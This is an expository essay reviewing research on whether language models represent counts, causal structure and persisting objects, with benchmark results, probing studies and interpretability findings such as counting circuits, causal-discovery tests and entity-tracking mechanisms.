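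Claude 3.5 Haiku starts with a vector for each token that already carries information about how many characters the token has. Several attention heads in the first layer then attend back towards the last line break. Each contributes a rough estimate of the number of characters since the break. The estimate is in effect the number of tokens since the break multiplied by an average length of about four characters, with a correction if those tokens were unusually long or short. The sum of the estimates puts the vector at a point on the twisting curve, and heads in the next layer make that position more precise.

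The model counts the width of earlier lines in a similar way, which produces a second curve, and other heads compare the two curves. Each head rotates the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a small offset, and responds strongly when the end of the line is near. Several heads with different offsets can together distinguish five remaining characters from 17, which one head can't do alone. Near the end of the network, the space remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

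Activation patching supports this account. When the researchers replaced the part of the vector that represented 42 characters with the average for another count, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. In files that record changes to code, the characters "@@" mark a place where counting may have to restart. Inserting them into ordinary prose produced something like an optical illusion. It diverted the counting heads' attention and disrupted the line break prediction, although it did not make the line longer.

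This is a count of real things, and it resembles approximate number in its imprecision. Early in the network, a probe's estimate of the count is typically off by about five characters, and the features that respond to particular counts cover wider ranges as the counts get larger. Anthropic has not published Claude 3.5 Haiku's training data, but the skill doesn't depend on images. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found it in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model trained only on text.

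### How far models can count exactly

A small network can learn to count exactly without any number words. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks on sequences of 1 to 20 symbols of one kind followed by an equal number of another kind. They modelled the task on one that Gordon gave to Pirahã adults. Nothing in the data named the quantities, and the researchers left out 4, 9, 14 and 17 to test whether the networks would generalise.

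Recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from each step to the next, developed a single internal count that went up during the first part and down during the second. Small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, got the same answers by recomputing the difference from all the earlier symbols at every step, without keeping a running total.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how far full-sized models can count. They showed 205 models a row of identical letters separated by commas and asked for the exact number, starting with one letter and adding another each time. The models could not use tools. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it is wrong more often than right. Across the models and settings where wrong answers set the limit, the median capacity was 50, and the highest was 627. These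 are some of the results with reasoning switched off, or for models that don't reason before answering:

| Model | Input | Counting capacity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Text | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger version | Text | 36 |
| GLM-5.2 | Text | 41 |
| Kimi K2 | Text | 76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Text and images | 72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Text and images | 94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Text and images | 179 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Text and images | 580 |

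The results depend on the symbols as well as the model. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. Repeated measurements can differ by 20–30%, so small differences in the table mean little. Dai and Fan did not test any GPT-6 model.

Unlike errors of the approximate number sense, the failures come suddenly. Models gave the exact count almost every time up to their limit. Accuracy then dropped from above 80% to below 20% as the count rose by about a tenth of that limit. Many wrong answers were round numbers or differed from the right answer by a round number. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 errors.

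Writing out their reasoning helped the models little. Among 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning it on increased token use by a median factor of 224, but the median change in capacity was zero. Dai and Fan suggest that a note such as "40 so far" is useless if nothing distinguishes the fortieth letter from the forty-first. A person would cross off the letters or keep a finger on the page. Copying out the row with a number beside each letter may not solve the problem, because the two models they tested on plain copying also made mistakes after a few hundred letters.

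A model's layers often contain information about the count even when its answer is wrong. Probes were trained on six open-weight models, using rows short enough for the models to count. In early layers, the probe's rounded estimate was exactly right 69–96% of the time, but accuracy dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer. On rows too long for a model to count, the early-layer estimate still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the last-layer estimate fell.

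The researchers also replaced the vectors for the last few letters of one row with vectors from a row of a different length, leaving the letters unchanged. In 10 of 13 cases, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, continued counting exactly from the other row's total. Two other models did so in fewer than half of cases. At least some large transformers therefore carry something like a running tally, unlike the small ones that Grant and colleagues trained.

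### Theorems and tallies

In 2026, AI systems proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A system that can do that but miscounts a row of letters would seem to grasp formal number but not the number of things in a collection. Formal number consists of rules and relations, such as seven being prime and coming after six. To find the number of things in a collection, one has to count or estimate.

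The proofs are strong evidence of competence with formal number, including the successor principle. A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1. It follows that the statement holds for every whole number. A system that finds new proofs of this kind is using the successor principle rather than just reciting it, so these proofs are better evidence of competence with the principle than any list of correct answers.

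They are much weaker evidence about text-only models, because most leading models are multimodal and their proofs can't show what text alone contributed. An older and smaller achievement is more useful. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that DeepSeekMath-V2, built on a text-only base model, had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which has the same base, counted only 10 letters in Dai and Fan's test with reasoning off. The two results come from different conditions, since DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote long chains of reasoning for its proofs. But they suggest that a model can learn a great deal of formal mathematics from text even if it counts poorly without reasoning.

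If the two kinds of number are separable, improving one should not reliably improve the other. The figures from Dai and Fan mostly fit this. Counting capacity correlated at only 0.24 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, and at 0.31 with scores on a programming benchmark. Some newer models also cannot count as far as older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 reached 179, while Claude Opus 4 reached 580, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 94, while GPT-5.4 reached 208. Conversely, human infants and the Nicaraguan homesigners can judge roughly how many things there are without having exact arithmetic.

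However, a separation between abilities doesn't show that the models have no concept of how many things are in a collection. A person who had to count 300 identical letters without pointing at them would probably fail too, but that wouldn't mean she doesn't understand what 300 letters are. If a model is told that Anna has seven cups and gives two away, and it answers "five" when asked how many are left, it is applying arithmetic to a described collection. It lacks a dependable way to go through many identical items one by one. A model with a programming tool can make up for that with a single line of code.

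This weakness is also hard to blame on a lack of senses, because the letters are in the model's own input, and it has as much contact with them as it could have with anything. Vision makes no consistent difference. An experimental version of the smaller DeepSeek-V4 with vision counted 139 letters, while the original counted 52. But Kimi did no better after gaining vision, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 50 with vision and 54 without.

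## Causality in models trained on text

When a language model counts the items in a list, its input contains the items, but a record of events doesn't contain causes in the same way. Two devices that work differently can leave identical records, so someone who reads only the record can't tell which device produced it.

### Why watching is not enough

Suppose Anna finds a box with a lamp and a buzzer. Without touching it, she notes once a minute for 100 minutes which of them is on:

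| | Buzzer on | Buzzer off |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 30 | 10 |
| Lamp off | 20 | 40 |

The lamp and the buzzer tend to be on together. Perhaps the lamp sets off the buzzer (lamp → buzzer). In that case the lamp comes on by itself 40% of the time, and the buzzer sounds in 75% of the minutes when the lamp is on and 33% of those when it is off. Or perhaps the buzzer sets off the lamp (buzzer → lamp). Then the buzzer sounds half the time, and the lamp is on in 60% of the minutes with buzzing and 20% of those without. Both graphs predict the same share of minutes with both on:

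P(lamp on) × P(buzzer on | lamp on) = 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30

P(buzzer on) × P(lamp on | buzzer on) = 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30

The other three cells match too, so another million minutes of watching wouldn't help. Switching the lamp on by hand would, because it overrides whatever normally controls the lamp:

if lamp → buzzer, P(buzzer on | do(lamp on)) = 0.75

if buzzer → lamp, P(buzzer on | do(lamp on)) = P(buzzer on) = 0.50

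In 100 tries, Anna would hear the buzzer about 75 times if the lamp controls it and about 50 times if it doesn't.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, which he calls association, intervention and counterfactual. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates them with medical questions: what a symptom indicates about a disease, whether taking an aspirin will cure my headache, and whether the aspirin stopped it. Information from a lower rung is generally not enough to answer questions on a higher one. Pearl concluded that a system that only fits observed data stays on the bottom rung, whatever it optimizes. A model trained only to predict the next token looks like a clear example of such a system.

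Passive data can sometimes reveal causal structure. If rain and a sprinkler wet a lawn independently, they are uncorrelated overall but correlated on mornings when the lawn is wet, because if it didn't rain, the sprinkler was probably on. Two effects of a common cause typically show the opposite pattern, correlated overall but uncorrelated when the cause is held fixed. But for Anna's box, and for many larger systems, somebody has to intervene to find the causal structure.

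### Reading about other people's experiments

A model trained on text may learn only associations between words, but many of those words report what happened when someone changed something. The web contains many reports of clinical trials and accounts of how people fixed a bug or a leaking tap. If Anna notes that she switched a lamp on 100 times and heard a buzzer 49 times, anyone who reads her notebook can infer that the lamp probably doesn't control the buzzer. Her data are still experimental when someone else reads them. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument in reply to Pearl.

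In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) also start from the fact that text contains causal knowledge, but they conjecture that language models sometimes succeed at causal questions because they recite that knowledge. A structural causal model is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on its causes. The paper defines a "meta" version, whose variables encode causal facts about other such models. For example, altitude affects temperature, and that fact leads people to write sentences saying so. A language model that learns the correlations among such sentences can answer correctly by reciting them.

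The dispute is therefore about whether a model can do more than recite. A model that only recites should fail on any causal system that nobody has described, and a model must handle such systems to meet the criterion for having the concept of causality.

Models do repeat causal claims from their training text. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues found in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) that a model given only the name and variables of Asia, a well-known test graph, could reproduce all its arrows. They also tested a language-model method that scored 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on a graph about Alzheimer's disease from a more recent study. A score of 1 would mean finding every arrow and adding no false ones. Some of the drop may reflect disagreement among the five experts behind the newer graph, which includes any arrow that at least two of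 them accepted.

### Corr2Cause

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, used letters as variable names to try to keep models from reciting causal facts from their training text. Their benchmark, Corr2Cause, has more than 200,000 items. Each item lists which variables correlate and which become independent once others are known, then states a causal claim, and the model must judge whether the claim follows. A claim that holds in only some of the causal graphs that fit the listed facts counts as not following, so the model doesn't have to determine which graph is correct in cases like Anna's box.

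In one item, all six pairs of the variables A, B, C and D correlate, but B and D are independent once A is known, and so are C and D. The question is whether it follows that A and B have a common effect. The correct answer is no, because although C could be a common effect, the same pattern would arise if C were a cause of B, and then A and B might have no common effect.

"Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?" (2023) tested whether seventeen language models could judge which causal claims follow from a set of stated correlations. The models performed close to chance, and GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100. A text-only model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.0 after training on about 200,000 items, but its score fell sharply when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. This became one of the most cited pieces of evidence for the "parrot" view, which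 holds that language models repeat patterns in text without understanding them.

Language models' poor results at inferring causation from correlation now look more like a result of how people asked the question. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, split the task into the steps of a standard causal discovery algorithm and gave the model one step at a time. Five models improved without further training, and the gains held when the variables were renamed.

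Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, got larger gains. In their method, the model proposes several candidate graphs. A separate program then repeatedly queries it about whether one variable would change if someone intervened on another, and shifts probability towards the graphs that match its answers. This raised GLM-5.1's score from 34.2 to 93.2. Nobody carries out these interventions, so the model gets no new evidence about the variables. The gain must come from splitting a hard inference into easier ones, which suggests that the model could already make the easier ones.

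Roy and Parbhoo also offer a proof that ordinary training cannot solve the task, but it assumes that training barely changes a model's internal features. Their main example compares a chain, A → B → C, with a fork, A ← B → C. These imply the same independencies, so neither a person nor a model could tell them apart from correlations alone.

### Taking away the familiar words

Another benchmark from 2023, CLadder, covers all three rungs and supplies the relevant probabilities in ordinary language. In one item, an alarm rings for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of those who do, and the model must decide whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the variables' names with placeholders such as X₁. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of which accept only text, and required an immediate yes or no.

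On questions about interventions, where guessing would give 50%, the average accuracy of the nine largest models fell from 64% to 57%. It fell further on two benchmarks of everyday causal reasoning, from 92% to 62% and from 81% to 63%.

The larger drops are weaker evidence than they look because everyday questions depend on knowing what the things are, and a person would also struggle with placeholders in place of every noun. CLadder is a fairer test because the numbers stay in the question, though the replacement sometimes left odd sentences, including a question about whether "X₂ coffee" would affect "ringing X₁". Reasoning before answering also helped. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, lost about 3 points on CLadder's intervention questions.

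More recent reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, give good reasons not to take this as causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions, and it scored 87%. In many questions about an average effect, comparing the first two percentages gives the answer. When they deleted the description of the causal graph, five leading models lost at most about 4 points. When they deleted numbers needed to work out the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

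Leading models also scored about 50% on a newer benchmark, CounterBench. The random forest scored 79% there after training on CLadder, so CounterBench seems to have shortcuts too, and the models may have failed partly because of its format. High scores on CLadder are still poor evidence of competence, because a test of causal reasoning needs questions that a reader who mistakes correlation for causation would get wrong.

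### When the correlation points the wrong way

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built artificial worlds of that kind. In the 50 test worlds, a hidden common cause made Y tend to fall as X rose, although setting X higher raised Y. Similarly, a hospital that gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients may find that people who take it die more often, even though the drug helps.

Xun trained small models from scratch on symbolic records of many such systems. All of them learned to predict what happens after an intervention, but they saw different kinds of evidence in the prompt, both in training and at test. The test asked how Y would respond to setting X:

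| Evidence in the prompt | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

It is unsurprising that the model failed when given only observations, because their correlations were misleading. When the prompt also included interventions, the model had the evidence it needed but often followed the correlation anyway. When Xun deleted the observations without retraining the model, it got 7 of 9 worlds right. The model had learned to use interventions, but observations in the same prompt suppressed that ability. The problem also appeared in a model with 0.93 billion parameters.

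The 41 correct answers overstate what the model learned from interventions. X had a positive effect in every training and test world, so a model that always output "up" would have been right every time. Xun found that the models had partly learned to do this. The interventions-only model got the direction wrong in 24 of 27 worlds taken from CLadder in which the effect was negative. After retraining on both positive and negative effects, it could identify the direction in worlds like those it trained on, but it still tended to output "up" on CLadder.

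These models were not trained on ordinary language, so the result suggests a possible weakness in large models but does not establish it. However, web text often mixes experimental findings with correlations, and a model trained on the relevant trial could still repeat a headline that contradicts it.

### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

A text-only model that had learned only the results of past experiments could not work out how a new box works. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a learner could learn how to experiment from examples of other people experimenting.

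Their argument divides the task into exploring and exploiting. Suppose an expert faces many different systems and always starts by setting each variable in turn and watching what changes, then uses the results to reach a goal. A learner that imitates records of this can easily copy the exploration, because the routine is the same every time. When the learner runs the routine on a new system, the results contain the causal information it needs, even if nobody has described that system. The learner must then choose the right action given those results, and nothing in principle prevents it from generalizing that skill from examples.

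To test this, Lampinen and colleagues created systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links and strengths in every episode. An expert first set each variable to 4 or −4, then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the best action. A neural network learned only to predict the expert's actions from records and never acted during training. D never affected E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 causal structures in the training data, though the two could correlate through a common cause. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E.

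The network ran its experiments, found the link and earned close to the best possible reward. Some simple strategies can also earn reward, so the researchers compared its choices with four of them. Two picked the variable most strongly related to the goal, either overall or after controlling for the others. The other two repeated whichever earlier action had given the goal variable its highest value, or had changed it most, reversing the action if the change was downward. The network's choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any of these strategies. The network was therefore doing more than following correlations, and it had not memorized the link from D to E, because no record contained that link.

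The network performed well only if it could act when it was tested. Performance fell sharply when passive observation replaced the exploration phase in both training and testing, though it was still better than with no information. The network also generalized less well when it was trained on fewer causal structures. It still generalized to some extent with 428 structures, but did so poorly with 195.

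Passive learning thus refutes the idea that a learner must have intervened during training to know how to use interventions. The result is consistent with Pearl's weaker claim, since the network still needed interventions to learn about each new system.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. It suits this question unusually well because it had been trained only to predict text, not on human ratings or its own actions. In each game, one feature (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, and the model was not told which. The model read a description of three identical objects, changed one feature of one object, picked that object and was told whether it had won. After three such experiments, it had to choose among three objects, each unique in a different feature.

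The prompt contained four example games, in which the secret feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the secret feature was the third, but only if the examples included explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning. Explanations are common in human writing, so this dependence may limit a model trained on text less than it seems to.

The search covered only three possible features, though, and none of the games had a hidden common cause. The researchers also picked the best of ten sets of examples, judging them by games with the two familiar features. When the person in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as she found the secret feature, Chinchilla did drastically worse on games where the feature was texture, which she always tested last. It seems to have learned a procedure that worked on new cases but was fairly fragile.

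### Thirty-two hypotheses

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and language models a version of the blicket detector, a machine that lights up for certain blocks, which children have to identify. Here the causal objects are called "nexioms". Each of the four objects may or may not be a nexiom, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets. The machine may need any one nexiom or all of them together, which doubles the number of hypotheses to 32.

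The "all" rule is harder to discover because tests of single objects reveal little about it. Suppose objects 1 and 2 are the nexioms, and a player tests each object by itself. Under the "any" rule, the machine lights up for 1 and 2 and stays dark for 3 and 4. Only one of the 32 hypotheses fits, so the four tests have supplied all log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. Under the "all" rule, the machine stays dark four times. If a machine without nexioms never lights up, 13 hypotheses are left, so the tests have supplied only log₂(32/13) ≈ 1.3 bits and the player has to try combinations.

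The study included 306 adults. One group chose their own tests, and a second watched the tests and results of someone in the first group. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests. Under the "all" rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of observers and 12% of proposers.

A language model that reads about experiments is in roughly the same position as the observers. Nearly half of the observers found the right objects, so it is possible to learn about causes by watching, though acting works better. The proposers' poor score suggests that planning tests isn't what helps people, but they may have been confused by seeing results from tests other than the ones they had in mind.

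The models played through text, choosing their own tests. Each had 24 attempts under each rule, and an attempt counted as a success only if the model got both the objects and the rule right:

| Player | Input the model accepts | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who ran their own tests | | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | Text and images | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | Text and images | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
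| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text and images | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning version | Text only | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | Text and images | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek, chat version | Text only | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult, but it is multimodal, so its result isn't evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. Of the two text-only DeepSeek models, the reasoning version never failed under the "any" rule, although the machine's name was invented and the model could find the nexioms only by testing. Both versions did badly under the "all" rule. Lack of vision probably doesn't explain this, because o4-mini accepts images and also did badly. The gap between the two DeepSeek versions suggests that reasoning before acting matters more than vision.

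The preference for "any" rules is also one of the few signs that models resemble people. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models shared this bias with adults, while young children are more open to "all" rules. Models could have learned it from text that adults wrote. In Samiei's study, though, models that chose the wrong objects had usually misjudged only one of the four, which was less common among people.

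Alderete and colleagues tested agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a harder version of the task, in which the rule changed partway through. Nearly all of the improvement over the basic agent came from adding an explicit sequence of stages, such as testing combinations and then evaluating hypotheses. A separate monitor helped agents notice that the old rule had stopped working. Neither addition reliably helped when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time.

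### Finding the fault in a failing system

The most demanding test so far is in *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), which puts models in charge of simulated systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. Each system has about 25 controls and a hidden causal model. The controls have realistic names, but a random process determines what each one does, so reciting facts about greenhouses is little help. The model being tested can run up to 15 experiments before it must recommend a fix and explain the cause of the drop.

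GPT-6 Astra got both the fix and the explanation right in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%. In one type of system, which closely resembles Xun's worlds, a model that simply followed the correlation would move a control in the wrong direction and fail every time. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix for 56% of these systems, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 38%. Nearly every attempt at systems with two independent faults failed.

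The low scores partly reflect the size of the search. Most open-weight models tested a control that mattered by itself in fewer than half of the systems. When any model tried a fix that worked, it almost always recommended that fix. The models therefore seem to struggle mainly with deciding what to try, rather than with understanding a successful experiment.

Another part of the benchmark supports this. It states the causal question or decision in advance and lets the model request observations or interventions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the apparently text-only DeepSeek-V4 models, answered 71% of the main questions correctly when it could request data, and 81% when it could also write code to analyse the data. Without data it answered 42% correctly, on a somewhat larger set of questions. This is good evidence that it can use new causal data, which a system that only repeated its training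 text could not do. But V4 also learned from records of tool use, so the ability may not come from reading alone.

### Does acting through text count as experience?

A model that types an instruction to put objects 1 and 3 on a machine has intervened in Pearl's sense, because it has set a variable from outside the system. Pearl's definition does not require a body. This kind of action appears to be enough for competence with causes.

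Whether such interaction is also sensorimotor experience depends on what the model acts on. When a model edits a line of code and runs the program, it reads and changes the code directly, because code is already made of symbols. It seems fair to call this a narrow form of perception and action, limited to the program. If the program produces the wrong output, that output is an effect of the program rather than a description of it, just as a stuck door's resistance is an effect of the door. Error messages are arguably a weaker example, because somebody wrote them in advance.

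The same argument doesn't extend to physical objects such as cups and doors. If a model sends instructions to a laboratory and reads that the liquid turned blue, a person or an instrument observed the change and described it in words. The model gains interventional evidence about a physical thing without perceiving it. Harnad could accept every result in Lampinen's and Samiei's studies and still say that the model has no direct grounding for "blue".

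Chinchilla was trained only on text and first acted during the test, so its success supports the claim that text can teach a learner how to find causes. Even strong performance by a model trained on runs of its own programs can't support that claim, because that model had already acted during training.

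## Persistence of unseen objects in models trained on text

To find the causes in a new system, a text-only model must track the things in it, including those the text no longer mentions. This entity tracking, which includes working out where an object is after it moves, is the nearest such a model can come to an infant's object permanence. A model can also treat an unexplained disappearance as improbable, much as babies in the drawbridge studies looked longer when a box seemed to vanish.

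Text leaves out a large part of what infants do. When a ball rolls behind a screen and a ball rolls out at the other side, a baby has to judge from its path and appearance whether it is the same ball. A writer who calls it "the ball" both times has already made that judgement. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) test video-generating models on continuous scenes, which don't come with objects already identified in this way.

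### A coin in a cup

Suppose Anna drops a coin into a cup in the kitchen. She carries the cup to the study, turns it upside down over a bowl and covers the bowl with a plate. Then she takes the cup back to the kitchen. The story mentions the coin only once, but a reader knows it is now in the bowl.

A model that relied on word association might answer "in a purse", because coins often are. It might also answer "in the cup", the only container in the same sentence as the coin, or "in the kitchen", the last place the story names. All three answers are wrong. The right one could still be a lucky guess, so a tester should also change the story:

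| Change | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The cup has a tight lid | The coin is in the cup, in the kitchen | Whether the answer depends on what happened, since nearly all the words are the same |
| Anna uses a "coft" instead of a coin | The coft is in the bowl | Whether the model can track a thing whose name has no associations |
| The bowl already holds another coin | The bowl holds two coins | Whether the model keeps a record for each thing or for each word |
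| Anna lifts the plate and the bowl is empty | Something must have removed the coin | Whether the model expects the coin to last |

### From beakers to boxes

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) reported early evidence that text models keep records of objects' states. They gave two models, BART and T5, descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, mix or drain them. A probe of the models' vectors recovered the final contents of about 75% of the beakers. They concluded that models can learn from text alone to represent the changing state of the things a text describes.

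In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) examined which beakers the probe got right. Each instruction affects at most two beakers, so most still held their original contents. Many others were empty, often because an instruction said to drain them, which reveals the answer regardless of what they held before. The probe was right on 86.8% of these easy cases, which made up 87.6% of the total, and on only 3.1% of the rest.

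Kim and Schuster then designed a harder test. A text lists the contents of seven numbered boxes and describes up to 12 changes, such as moving a book from one box to another, and the model has to name everything in a given box. GPT-3, trained mainly on ordinary text, mostly repeated the initial contents. A version of GPT-3.5, trained on code as well, still gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to the same box.

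One variant included the instruction to move "the contents" of a box without naming them, which resembles carrying the coin in its cup. GPT-3.5 had some success at this, but as the number of changes grew, its accuracy fell towards that of a program that guesses among the objects mentioned with the box.

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) confirmed the benefit of code with open models. A model trained on code can still be text-only, but code may show persistence more clearly than stories do. A variable in a program keeps its value until some line changes it, and predicting the rest of the program often depends on that value.

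More recently, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) found tracking in much smaller models, using short stories about people tidying their rooms. In one test, a character leaves a photo in a bag, and the test compares the probabilities a model gives to her later taking it out of the bag and taking it out of a drawer where it has never been. This is fairly close to a looking-time experiment, since it compares a possible event with an impossible one.

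A Pythia model with 410 million parameters did about as well as people, who chose the right continuation 79% of the time. The largest Pythia model reached 90%, and two models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters each, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were right nearly every time. People had 40 seconds to read a story and then 15 to answer, whereas a model can attend to every word of the story while it answers. The comparison therefore measures memory more than understanding of objects.

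Word association doesn't explain these results. When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with nonsense words, such as "coft" for "coin", accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. It also barely changed when the character in the story put a cathedral or happiness into a basket, so the models' tracking doesn't seem to depend on whether the thing could physically fit in the container.

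A simpler shortcut is still possible, because the right answer in the example stories is always the last container that the text gives for the object. A program that stored only this would get them all right but fail on Anna's coin, which the text doesn't mention again after the first sentence. Kim and Schuster's test is harder partly because the model has to say what is in a box, so it also has to leave out objects that are no longer there. This may be why they found no tracking in GPT-3, which has more than 400 times as many parameters as the small Pythia model.

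### How a model looks up an object

Suppose the text is "The coin is in the cup, the key is in the bowl, the ring is in the box. The bowl contains the", and the model has to supply the next word. It must first bind each object to its container, meaning that it has to store which goes with which. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, traced this process in CodeLlama-13B, a text model trained heavily on code, by patching its attention heads. They used numbered boxes, but the steps would be the same for Anna's things:

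1. In early layers, heads at the first mention of "bowl" attend to the words around it and pick up the position of the object that goes with it. The key is the second object.
2. In middle layers, heads at the second mention of "bowl" attend back to the first and copy that position.
3. Other heads copy it from there to the last word, "the", where the model makes its prediction.
4. In later layers, heads at the last word use the position to attend to "key" and make it the most probable next word.

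This chain mainly carries "second", not "key". If a researcher replaces "second" with "third" from another passage, the model tends to answer "ring".

Using an object's position in the list to retrieve it works well for a few objects but not for a long list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models and found that position becomes imprecise in the middle of the list. With 20 groups of items, position accounted for only about 20% of one small model's answers in the middle. Models compensate with two other mechanisms, one that finds the group containing the word in the question and one that uses a pointer leading directly to the answer. Combining all three mechanisms predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

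None of this requires the model to update anything. To find out what happens after a change, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used a text in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and somebody swaps them. A model could rewrite its record at once, so that R goes with the sock. Or it could leave the original pairs alone and apply the swap only when a question comes. If the boxes have positions *i* and *j*, the second method amounts to a rule for looking things up:

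ρ(*i*) = *j*, ρ(*j*) = *i*, and ρ(*k*) = *k* for every other box.

For a question about R, the model would turn position 0 into position 1 and fetch the object originally there, the sock. Patching supported this second account. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

Tang and colleagues also found no running record of the scene. By probing the vector at the end of the question, they could determine with nearly 90% accuracy whether a mentioned object was in the box the question was about. Their accuracy in reading the location of every mentioned object from the same vector was below 30%, though still above chance. The model seems to work out an object's location from the earlier text only when it is needed. That can be enough to give the right answer, but infants seem to do something different,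 since they have no transcript to consult and must keep some record of the hidden toy.

### One record for each word

The way models handle removal is less reliable. When a text said that somebody took an object out of a box, Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama attached a kind of "removed" tag to the object's name. The tag made the model less likely to name that object in answer to any later question, whichever box the question was about. In the standard test this does no harm, because no two objects share a name. The researchers therefore wrote texts in which it should lead to errors, and counted how often the models wrongly left the object out:

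| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody removes a hat from a box that never held one, while another box holds a hat | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold a pill, and somebody removes one of the pills | 56% | 27% |
| Somebody removes a peach and then puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

The first text is a poor test because a person might also assume the writer had named the wrong box. The second is the most informative about object permanence. Babies in Wynn's experiments seem to keep a separate record for each of two identical dolls, while these models partly rely on a single record for the word "pill". If Anna has a coin in the cup and another in the bowl and spends the first, such a model may lose track of the second as well. Deleting the tag from CodeLlama's vectors restored the missing pill in 73% of the failures, which is good evidence that the tag was the main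 cause.

### A board that the text never shows

The board game Othello is a stricter test of persistence than these stories, because each square appears at most once in a list of moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another disc of the player's colour. Each disc stays in place for the rest of the game, but later moves on other squares can change its colour many times.

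In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves, with no information about the board or the rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't simply have memorized games.

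A probe with two layers could read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's vectors with an error rate as low as 1.7%. For a model with random weights, the rate was about 26%. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, the researchers changed the state of one square inside it, for instance from white to black. They shifted the vector **x** step by step until the probe reported the board they wanted, B′:

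**x**′ = **x** − α ∂L(*p*(**x**), B′)/∂**x**.

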